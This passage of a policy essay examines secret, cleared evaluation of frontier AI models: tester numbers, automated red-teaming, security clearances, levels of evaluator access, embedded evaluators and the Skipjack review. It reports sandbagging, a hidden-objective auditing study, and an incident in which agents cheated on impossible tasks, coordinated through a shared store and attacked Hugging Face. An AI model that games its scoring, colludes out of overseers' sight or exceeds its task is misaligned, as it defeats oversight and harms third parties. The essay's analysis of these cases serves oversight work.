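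Anthropic's open demonstration fits this pattern, since participants found a universal jailbreak that its invited testers had not, though the two groups probably faced different defenses. Finding some faults also takes a variety of testers that is hard to get by picking the best hackers. For example, a tester who speaks only English won't notice that a model insults people in Tamil. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an American exercise with 457 people enrolled and a Singaporean one that tested for bias across nine countries and their languages.

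### Whether deeper access makes up for small numbers

For some faults, the deeper access that cleared testers might have matters more than the number of testers. Someone who can use only Fable 5, for instance, can't measure the full hacking ability of Mythos 5. If each person's chance p of finding a fault is zero, the chance that at least one of n people finds it, 1 − (1 − p)^n, is also zero, whether n is 2,000 or 2 million. One cleared tester with the right access could find such a fault in an afternoon.

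For faults that both groups can find, deeper access must greatly increase p. In the example, 40 correlated testers would each need a 19% chance of finding the fault, 190 times that of one member of the public, to match 2,000 independent members of the public. That seems plausible for a fault that is obvious in the training records, but much less plausible for one that appears only after weeks of personal conversation or when a model does a job that no tester has ever done. In those cases, the cleared team's p may be close to zero, and testers can't learn which conversation would reveal the fault by reading the weights.

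The contests, the bounty study and the network experiment don't show how many more faults testers find with deeper access, because none of them gave the same people shallow and then deep access to a model. Deeper access may also make testers more alike, since those who use the same tool to read a model's internals all depend on what that tool can detect.

### Automated testers

AI agents could make up for the shortage of human testers. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) makes the common argument that human red teams are slow and expensive, produce uneven work, and miss some kinds of attack. It favors combining automated testing with human oversight. Agents would also suit a secret program because software needs no background investigation, though officials would have to approve it for a secure network.

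AI agents are already good at some of this work. Lin and colleagues also ran agents on the university network, and their system, ARTEMIS, placed second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. One version cost about $18 an hour, versus $60 for a human tester. ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with programs that require clicking through windows. Models have improved a lot since then, so these results probably understate what agents can now find.

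A thousand copies of one agent, however, may miss the same weaknesses more often than a thousand people would. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) compares repeated attempts by several models to break into the same deliberately vulnerable system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs, but it never took a password from one service and tried it on another. More runs would make its usual successes more certain but would still miss any weakness that depends on that step. GPT-4o-mini fully succeeded in only 56% of its runs but took 98 different paths in 100 attempts, so one model can produce plenty of variety. A busy program might choose the agent with the best success rate, which could be the one that tries a narrower range of attacks.

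Training an agent to attack better can further narrow the range of attacks it tries. Tava (2026, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*) trained a small open model to attack another and rewarded it only for success. During training, the attacker's typical success rate rose from about 4% to 40%. Tava measured variety by how much the attacks on the same target differed in meaning, and by the end of three runs it had fallen to 61% to 63% of its original level. In two of the runs variety rose before it fell, so a shorter experiment would have suggested that training makes attacks more varied.

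That was a small study, and Tava decided when to stop partly based on interim results. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports more mixed findings. An untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best of the trained attackers, but among the trained ones, the more successful also tended to be more varied. Attackers can become more successful without losing variety, but measuring only success won't show whether variety has fallen.

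When many people used AI to search the code of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, they often found the same bugs. Willy Tarreau, whose comment Willison (2026) reproduced, wrote that the kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week. In 2026 it was getting five to ten a day, and most were correct. But developers also began to see duplicates every day, which Tarreau said had never happened before. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes Torvalds, who leads the project, complaining of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". According to new kernel documentation, several researchers often reported a bug found with AI on the same day.

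AI thus seems to have raised both p and the correlation. This hardly matters for bugs that the common tools can find, because somebody will find them anyway. Developers can't tell from the duplicate reports how many bugs those tools all miss, but the duplicates do show that the number of people submitting reports has become a poor measure of how many different searches have taken place.

A secret program could reduce the problem by using agents built on several companies' models. Lin and colleagues tested one version of ARTEMIS that ran only on GPT-5 and another that mixed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each submitted 11 findings, and 55% of the first version's were valid, compared with 82% of the second's. They attributed the difference mainly to the strength of the models, so the result doesn't show that mixing helps by itself. The program's own model might well be the strongest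 tester available, but it could be a bad choice for testing itself. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. A tester that shares the target's weaknesses may also mark the target's mistakes as correct.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*, the kernel developers responded to the duplicates by requiring people to report AI-found bugs in public, where others can see what is already known. Cleared teams in separate compartments couldn't share their findings this way. Someone with access to all of their work would have to compare what each team had tried, including the searches that found nothing, and direct the next team to search elsewhere.

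## Finding and clearing the experts

The program has to assemble a cleared team before anyone can direct it. Suppose it invites a computer scientist at an American university who studies how models behave when they appear to detect a test. She is a US citizen, has never held a clearance and wants to help.

### From invitation to first day

She can't apply for a clearance on her own. A federal agency, or a contractor that does classified work, has to sponsor her for a job that requires access. If she works as a contractor while staying on the university's payroll, the university also needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts about 95% of federal background investigations and also vets institutions. It aims to finish 90% of the institutional cases within 14 days of receiving the paperwork, but the process doesn't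 suit universities well. ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), from the National Archives office that oversees classified information, record that contractors' representatives complained in March that DCSA assesses universities as if they were companies.

An agency could also borrow her under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to the government and share the cost of their pay. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, an Institute for Law & AI study of how the government could bring in AI experts during a crisis, examined this and other hiring routes and found that even the expedited ones routinely take three to six months. Some of that time may overlap with the clearance process.

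She then fills out a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, finances, foreign contacts and drug use. Investigators return about 4% of applications because something is missing or wrong, and a correction can take weeks, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform.

The official processing time starts when the applicant submits the form, so it excludes time spent tracing old addresses. In figures that DCSA presented in September 2026, an initial Top Secret clearance for someone in industry took 243 days on average. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers, reported that this included 20 days for initiation, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. A Secret clearance took 197 days.

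During the investigation, officials check records and interview the applicant's family, friends, neighbors, employers and colleagues. Foreign contacts can count against an applicant, and an AI researcher may have dozens of foreign coauthors and former students.

An adjudicator then decides whether the findings make her a risk. This step now takes longer than the investigation, partly because DCSA worked through its backlog of investigations and many cases reached the adjudicators at once. In March 2026 they had 3,000 cases waiting at the Top Secret level and 9,000 at the Secret level.

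She will probably be cleared. The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which reviews proposed refusals for contractors, told the March meeting that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favorably. In one year his office examined 1,024 written cases against applicants and rejected 90 as factually or legally wrong. But the 98% includes people who had already passed once, and people with an obvious problem may never apply, so a first-time applicant's chances could be somewhat lower.

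Being eligible for a clearance doesn't admit an evaluator to a compartment. The program has to nominate her separately, and without access to the compartment she may see very little of the model she came to test. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence takes at least six months, and often closer to a year or more. Contractors complained in March that the military departments had left problems with the nomination process unresolved for over a year. But an Air Force pilot program had cut processing times by 60% to 80%, which suggests that much of this delay is administrative and that other departments could avoid it too.

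Finally, she needs somewhere secure to work. Contractors reported that officials take 12 to 18 months to accredit a secure facility. If her university applied on the day she submitted her form, she could have her clearance four months or more before the facility was ready. She could travel to a national laboratory or a contractor's site instead. Congress has set up a pilot program that lets universities and small contractors do classified work on a provider's systems without building their own facilities. That might suit an evaluator who only needs to query a model from a terminal.

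Setting up her building pass, computer and accounts normally takes a few more weeks. If a room is available and nothing goes wrong, she might run her first test nine months after the invitation, but a year wouldn't be surprising.

### When the Energy Department is in charge

If the Energy Department ran the program, as Harris and Harris suggest, an evaluator might need a Q clearance. The department issues its own clearances because it is responsible for Restricted Data, a legal category that covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of the material used in them. Q is the higher of its two clearance levels, above L.

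The background investigation for an Energy Department clearance is much the same as for other departments' clearances. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, places Q access in the same investigative tier as Top Secret and L access in the same tier as Secret. The main differences are that Energy officials decide whether to grant the clearance and that a Q holder can see the Restricted Data her job requires. A Top Secret clearance from another department wouldn't automatically give her the same access at an Energy laboratory.

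A secret AI program wouldn't need Q clearances for all its evaluators, since most of a model's faults have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. But someone testing whether the model can help design a warhead would need to know whether its answers were right, and that knowledge may be Restricted Data.

The 243 days don't apply to the Q clearance, because the department reports its own times. ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025) says adjudication became modestly faster but the overall picture changed little. The department no longer reinvestigates Q holders on a fixed schedule. It relies on continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check official records for signs of trouble. It opens a new investigation only if officials can't resolve an alert or something the person has reported.

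### What the 243 days measure

Until recently, DCSA usually published the average for the fastest 90% of cases. By that measure, an industry Top Secret clearance took 227 days in the last quarter of 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The new figure of 243 days includes all cases, so the difference doesn't show that the process slowed by 16 days.

If nine applicants wait 200 days each and a tenth waits 700 because investigators have trouble checking her years abroad, the fastest 90% average 200 days, but all ten average 250. AI researchers who have lived or worked in several countries could easily be among the slow cases, so the old measure, which left out the slowest tenth, would have been a particularly bad guide to their wait.

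Other official figures cover different people or only part of the process. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* gives 205 days for the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases across the whole government, not just industry. A later supplement from the Council gives 60 days at the Top Secret level, but that covers only the investigation, so a program that planned around it would get its evaluators months late.

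The timeliness statistics are also unreliable. GAO compared summary statistics for one quarter of 2024 with the underlying case records at seven agencies that together report on more than 90% of people with clearances. It found that 86% of the timeliness figures were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more. Most of the errors came from a calculation method that didn't follow official guidance and affected 95% of clearances. As a result, much of the data given to Congress and the public for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait.

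Officials told GAO that they had corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onward, so the 243-day figure may not contain that error. But GAO couldn't check whether the underlying case records were accurate, and it found no adequate process for catching other mistakes. The figure is therefore best read as about eight months.

It is also hard to tell whether the wait is getting shorter. Czyz (2026), in *Personnel Vetting*, told Congress on behalf of GAO that average times for a first Top Secret clearance lengthened from fiscal year 2022 to 2025. The Performance Accountability Council reports improvement since then. But the number of open investigations at DCSA grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, and the council itself treats that number as an indicator of future wait times.

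Frontier models change much faster. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that a model typically led its capabilities index for roughly seven weeks, about a fifth of the 243 days. If the program invited the computer scientist to test a worrying new model, several better ones would probably have appeared before she could start.

An evaluator wouldn't need a new clearance for each model, so the wait matters most when the program starts, when it meets an unexpected problem and when it replaces someone. The bug bounty results suggest it should replace people regularly. A team of 40 that replaced a quarter of its members each year would need ten new clearances annually. If each took 243 days, about seven people would be waiting at any time, and the program would have to choose them eight months before it knew which skills it needed for the next model.

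### How many people there might be

About 4.2 million people were eligible to see classified information in 2019, including 1.3 million at the Top Secret level, according to ClearanceJobs, which used the last count that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had published. Some no longer used their access, and very few evaluated AI models.

There is no reliable count of AI evaluators, with or without clearances. People who do this work may call themselves safety researchers, security engineers or biologists, and companies are reluctant to describe their staff in detail. Officials told the Institute for Law & AI that even the government had no full list of its own cleared AI security experts. CAISI had slightly more than 20 staff when the institute wrote its study. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employed hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, and universities,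 nonprofits and FFRDCs had others. A national total in the low thousands seems reasonable, but it is a guess.

Many of the experts aren't citizens. The institute cites research showing that most people with AI doctorates in the United States were born abroad. Some have since become citizens, so the share who can't get a clearance is smaller than the share born abroad, but nobody seems to have measured how many evaluators can't get one.

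Noncitizens can't hold a regular clearance. The government can give a noncitizen a Limited Access Authorization if she has a rare skill that it urgently needs and can't readily find in a citizen, but the authorization goes no higher than Secret and covers only specified information. A program that classified its model as Top Secret would have to exclude even a permanent resident who had spent her whole career in American laboratories.

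Citizens may refuse clearance because of the secrecy it requires. People who receive classified access sign a secrecy agreement that binds them for life, and those admitted to intelligence compartments also agree to submit relevant writing for government review before they publish it. An academic may not want to spend two years on work she can't publish, and a researcher who publicly campaigns for AI safety may fear having to stay silent about a serious fault she finds. There appears to be no survey of how many would refuse for these reasons.

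The Performance Accountability Council admits that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting. The forms are also a tempting target for spies. Czyz reminded Congress that in 2015 hackers compromised the vetting files of more than 22 million people. Agencies also often treat any drug use in the past year as disqualifying, even marijuana use in a state where it is legal. The choice of agency could matter as well, since several researchers at AI companies told the institute that they would be less likely to join a program run by the Department of Homeland Security.

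Experts who are willing to do this work may still be unavailable. Leading AI researchers can earn seven or eight figures a year, while federal salaries are limited to six. Many own shares in the companies whose models they would test, and they might have to sell those shares or stay out of some of the work. The few who already have clearances also get offers from agencies and contractors. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI corps in 2024, and several had left by the following year.

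The table shows how much these obstacles might reduce the number of experts. Every figure is an assumption, and each percentage applies to the people left from the row above.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the US who could evaluate a frontier model well | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| US citizens | 40%: 400 | 50%: 1,000 | 60%: 2,400 |
| Willing to accept the secrecy, vetting and pay | 10%: 40 | 25%: 250 | 40%: 960 |
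| Able to get the clearance | 80%: 32 | 90%: 225 | 95%: 912 |
| Available that year, without a serious conflict of interest | 20%: 6 | One third: 75 | 50%: 456 |

The low and high totals are both unlikely, because all five guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. The middle column's 75 evaluators would fill the 40-person team imagined earlier and leave 35 as replacements. But a program would want specialists in hacking, biology, persuasion and the internals of models, and people who know both AI and one of these other fields very well are extremely rare. The 75 might include only two or three who could judge a model's advice on altering a virus.

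Approving every applicant would raise the middle total only from 75 to 83. Persuading half of the eligible citizens to take part, rather than a quarter, would double the 75 to 150. The program would therefore gain more from better terms, such as a clear right to publish whatever isn't secret, than from more lenient adjudicators.

It could also teach people who already have clearances to test models. If one in a thousand of the 1.3 million Top Secret holders were suitable, that would be 1,300 people, far more than the middle estimate. They would include doctors, lawyers, linguists and accountants, who might notice model errors in their own fields that an AI researcher would miss. Few could study a model's internals, and all would have passed through the same selection, but they could reasonably stand in for some of the ordinary users whom a secret program excludes. However, they already have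 jobs, and according to ClearanceJobs, demand for cleared workers was well ahead of supply.

### Shortening the wait

Interim access is the quickest remedy. Most new federal workers already start before their vetting is complete, once officials have made a preliminary decision based on a few quick checks. Thirteen agencies made more than 144,000 such favorable decisions in 2025, saving an average of 132 days each. However, these decisions don't give workers access to classified information. *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide for hiring managers, points out that the interim clearance for contractors is a separate procedure with no published processing time.

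Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that interim clearances can save several months, but that some agencies restrict them so heavily that the holder can do little useful work. A secret program could plan for this by giving interim evaluators a terminal and a narrow set of questions, and reserving the training records for people with full access. The interim evaluators could then find faults that show up in conversation. A compartmented program would have to write its own rules to allow even that, since an interim clearance doesn't normally give access to a compartment.

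Transferring an existing clearance can be even faster. Pentagon officials take up to two days to accept a worker who has already passed vetting for another Pentagon body. The institute found that transfers between departments can take weeks or months, because agencies interpret the standards differently and sometimes repeat parts of the review.

Unresolved alerts from continuous vetting have also delayed people joining new programs, according to a contractor representative cited in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026). The system produces about 1.13 new alerts requiring action each quarter for every hundred people enrolled, so a team of 40 could expect roughly two a year. That is manageable unless an alert involves someone the team can't replace, such as the only person who understands the model's behavior in Arabic. DCSA has not promised a deadline for resolving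 alerts.

The institute also recommends a special track that would move AI experts to the front of the queue in an emergency. The track would need extra adjudicators as well as investigators, because adjudication accounts for more than half of the 243 days. Without more staff, other applicants would wait longer. The government's goal for people in the highest-risk positions is 75 days from start to finish. Even if the special track met that goal, it would take longer than the seven weeks a typical model stays in the lead.

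The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would recruit experts from companies, universities, nonprofits and FFRDCs, clear them in advance, and train them together perhaps twice a year. They would keep their ordinary jobs until a crisis, then serve as special government employees, who can work up to 130 days a year under somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules.

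One advantage of such a reserve for a secret program is that more people would test the model. Because 130 days is about half a working year, 80 reservists could do roughly the work of 40 full-time testers. A first Top Secret clearance costs the government a little over $5,000, so clearing all 80 would cost not much more than $400,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

But the institute designed the corps for emergencies lasting days or weeks. An AI company might lend its best security researcher for two weeks after an attack on the power grid. It would be much less willing to lend her to a government competitor for half of every year, and she might not want to go. Reservists would also need regular classified work, because a contractor who has had no classified access for more than 24 months generally needs a new clearance.

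Contracts would be a less ambitious way to keep experts ready. An agency that had already agreed on general terms with several organizations could order a round of testing within weeks, or at most a month or two. FFRDCs are the easiest partners because many of their staff are already cleared. Private companies have more of the relevant experts, and the institute would let them lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which currently excludes them. Most of the personal conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees don't apply to contractors' employees. That makes recruitment easier, but an evaluator could be testing a model built by a company whose shares she owns.

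These measures would mostly help people who can already get a clearance. The institute left noncitizens out of its study, although it acknowledged that they make up a significant part of the country's AI security talent. In the table's middle column, noncitizens are 1,000 of the 2,000 people who could do the work. A reserve corps could have the other 1,000 ready sooner, but the program would still have to either give noncitizens work at the Secret level or below to test or do without them.

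## What cleared evaluators may see and report

After waiting eight months for her clearance, the computer scientist still can't test anything until the program decides what to show her, a choice that matters as much as the number of testers. It could give her a chat window, which would give her much the same access as an AI company's paying customers. It could also let her read the model's training records, which customers never see.

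### Levels of access

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) places access on a scale from black-box, where a tester sends questions and reads the answers, to white-box, where the tester can examine everything inside the model.

A tester who can only query a model can prove that a fault exists and count how often it appears. She can't prove that a fault is absent, because her next query might reveal it, and she usually can't find its cause. Tlaie and Farrell compare testing this way to doing biology without a microscope. A cleared tester limited to queries has only one advantage over the public, which is that she can start earlier.

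An evaluator who gives the same dangerous task to versions of a model with and without safeguards learns what the model can do and how much of it the safeguards block. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside biology and hacking specialists both versions. Some testers also saw the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Reading it can reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to a version without safeguards and to the chain of thought, neither of which customers got.

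Fine-tuning lets a tester find out how dangerous a model could become if someone trained its safeguards away, but it takes a lot of computing power and skill. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, its staff trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review the methods and results rather than repeat the work, because few organizations outside the big AI companies could have done so. The assessors' advice changed the final experiment. Still, a cleared evaluator who is allowed to fine-tune a model but lacks the computing power can only review other people's work.

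Access to a model's weights and internal activity lets testers look for the causes of its behavior. They can strengthen or suppress a feature and see whether the behavior changes, as OpenAI's researchers did with the toxic characters in GPT-4o. They can also look for backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it encounters a certain phrase. Testers can do all this without a copy of the model under what Tlaie and Farrell call "de facto white-box" access, which lets them run any analysis they like on the developer's system. That arrangement would suit a secret program well. The public can do such work only on open-weight models.

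Training records and incident logs show where a fault came from and whether the model has already done harm inside the organization. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues, much as Hastings-Woodhouse does, that testing only the finished model comes too late. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, also points out that many risks depend on the procedures around a model. For example, a tester can't learn from the model whether the company monitors every computer that runs it.

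In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams with different levels of access to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only query the model and failed to find it. Four teams and one model are too few to measure the value of access in general, but the result supports the argument that deeper access can make up for having fewer evaluators.

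### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack by running tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, on a collection of exercises called ExploitGym. Some of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research working under contract to METR.

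METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks.

The trouble began with impossible exercises. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken in the required way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they quickly worked out how to produce the secret codes that were supposed to prove success. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject codes obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR understood that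 OpenAI had never switched on this check.

Public testing could hardly have uncovered this, because about 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the evidence was in OpenAI's records. METR received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought, and the contents of the message board.

But METR couldn't send any prompts to the internal model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. A higher level of access therefore doesn't always include the lower ones. METR had records that no customer could see, but it couldn't prompt the model as customers of a released model can, so it couldn't test whether the agents would have behaved differently with other instructions.

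OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had asked METR to add. The questions didn't cover how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, which could have explained much of the behavior. METR couldn't pursue this because it was out of scope.

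The original plan allowed two days on site, but METR and its colleagues came back twice, for six days in all, and the extra visits made a big difference. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the material was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler rule. They did not learn until the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' work, was an agent's name. An evaluator who gets one short visit might never discover such a mistake.

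Three people couldn't read all this material in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. METR found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They noticed no lies, but they weren't confident they would have noticed them.

Contracts with OpenAI, rather than security clearances, governed METR's access. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account, though METR could describe the terms and say whether anything important was missing. METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except in the places it marked. OpenAI let METR quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning in the published account, while the private report had more than 100. METR also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from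 inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its drafting choices.

The Decoder reports that the day before METR reached its agreement with OpenAI, it proposed that outside investigators be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyze their training data. METR could not run OpenAI's internal model or analyze its training data.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same promise. The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic said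 this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that METR had started work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all the relevant information, because some would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see the information and publish their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, offices and access to tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

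UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can also publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier need permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised. The table compares some of the terms at the two companies.

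| | What the evaluators do | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices with near-employee access | Its own reports without approval; Anthropic can remove only narrow categories, such as customer data |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow biosafety reviews | Results that Anthropic permits |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people check for four months whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether it would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
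| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyze model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Findings as the work progresses |

The companies still decide much of what the evaluators examine. METR's first OpenAI assessment covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

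Employees also have to feel free to talk to evaluators. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for mishandling sensitive information, and that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

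None of these arrangements appears to require a government clearance. The evaluators work under contracts whose terms the companies can relax when they choose. The arrangements have shown that outsiders can study unreleased models in depth without the public getting access, a point that supporters of cleared testing need to establish. But most of the work has barely begun, so it is too early to judge how many faults the evaluators will find or whether the companies will act on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

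### What need-to-know would take away

Trade secrets already restrict what these evaluators see. In a secret program, the need-to-know rule could restrict them much more.

An evaluator might not know what she was missing. OpenAI had described later attacks on its own systems in a public talk, so METR could report that the dates it covered left them out. In a secret program, a team investigating two weeks of an incident might never learn that the incident had lasted longer. Its report could then mislead readers even if it was honest and accurate.

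Separate teams also couldn't easily combine their findings. Suppose a biology team finds that the model is bad at designing viruses. In another compartment, a second team has logs showing that the model often recognizes tests and sometimes does badly on purpose. The logs make the biologists' result less reassuring, but neither team knows that the other has anything relevant.

The companies may create a milder version of the same problem. Reuters reports that they discussed having their employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring anyone from being embedded at two companies at once. These measures would protect trade secrets but make it harder for one person to notice the same fault in two companies' models.

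Prepublication review limits what evaluators can tell everyone else. The sample contracts OpenAI published in 2025 required testers to get written approval before publishing, and the company's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. The contracts also made an unreleased model's answers, and any work testers based on them, confidential until OpenAI released the model to the public. A secret program would never release its model, so under the same terms its evaluators' notes could stay confidential for as long as the program remained secret. The government has already shown some reluctance to publish, as CAISSI stopped publishing its own test results in 2026.

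Even when evaluators can publish their conclusions, outsiders may not be able to check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this can happen even when a company cooperates. Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview staff for the project, which began before the embedded arrangement. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

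Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check but said, reasonably, that the details could help others speed up too. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

A secret program could partly solve this by giving a second cleared team the same evidence without telling it what the first had concluded. If the two disagreed, someone would have to find out why. This would require more of the few available experts, and both teams might share blind spots, but it would be much better than having nobody repeat the work.

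### The Skipjack panel

The US government tried a small outside review of a secret technology in 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed a cipher called Skipjack for chips that would encrypt telephone calls and other communications but let officials with legal authorization decipher them. Many people distrusted a cipher they couldn't examine, so the president offered outside experts access to the classified details and asked them to report their findings publicly.

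The government invited 11 experts, who would have to get security clearances and keep the details secret. Six declined. The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif. They were well qualified, but Maher was already working on an AT&T telephone device that used the chip, and Kent already knew some of the NSA's other classified ciphers.

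Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) write in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* that they met for three days in June and three in July, and did separate tasks in between. Skipjack's designer explained every feature of the cipher to them, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described the team's attempts to break it. The report is dated July 28, 37 days after the panel first met.

Dozens of NSA evaluators had already attacked Skipjack, many of them for at least a year. The panel acknowledged that it didn't have time for anything on that scale, so it mostly reviewed how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher, and added some tests of its own. Denning also asked Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer outside the panel, to suggest tests. But the panel ran its main statistical tests on an NSA supercomputer with help from NSA staff.

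Anyone who knew the key lengths could check one of its conclusions without secret information. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long and those of DES, the standard public cipher, were 56, so Skipjack had 2^24, or about 17 million, times as many keys to try. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as trying every DES key did in 1993.

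The panel also concluded that there was no significant risk of someone breaking the cipher without trying every key. Outsiders couldn't see the cipher to check this, so they had to trust five people who had largely relied on the NSA's account of its own work.

As far as anyone has publicly shown, the panel was right. The government declassified Skipjack in 1998, and cryptographers soon began attacking it. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir found an attack on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 steps, though it was only slightly faster than trying every key. The full cipher remained unbroken, but its safety margin was smaller than readers might have guessed from the panel's confident wording.

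The best-known fault involved the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), a block of data in each encrypted message that officials needed to recover the message's key. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could send a fake LEAF.

The receiving device checked each LEAF with a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the data. A checksum that short would accept a random fake about once in 65,536 attempts. Blaze needed about 42 minutes on average to find a fake that passed, using a prototype card. A user could then keep Skipjack's strong encryption while leaving officials nothing they could use to decipher the message. Blaze needed a device to experiment with, but he didn't have to break the cipher or know how it worked.

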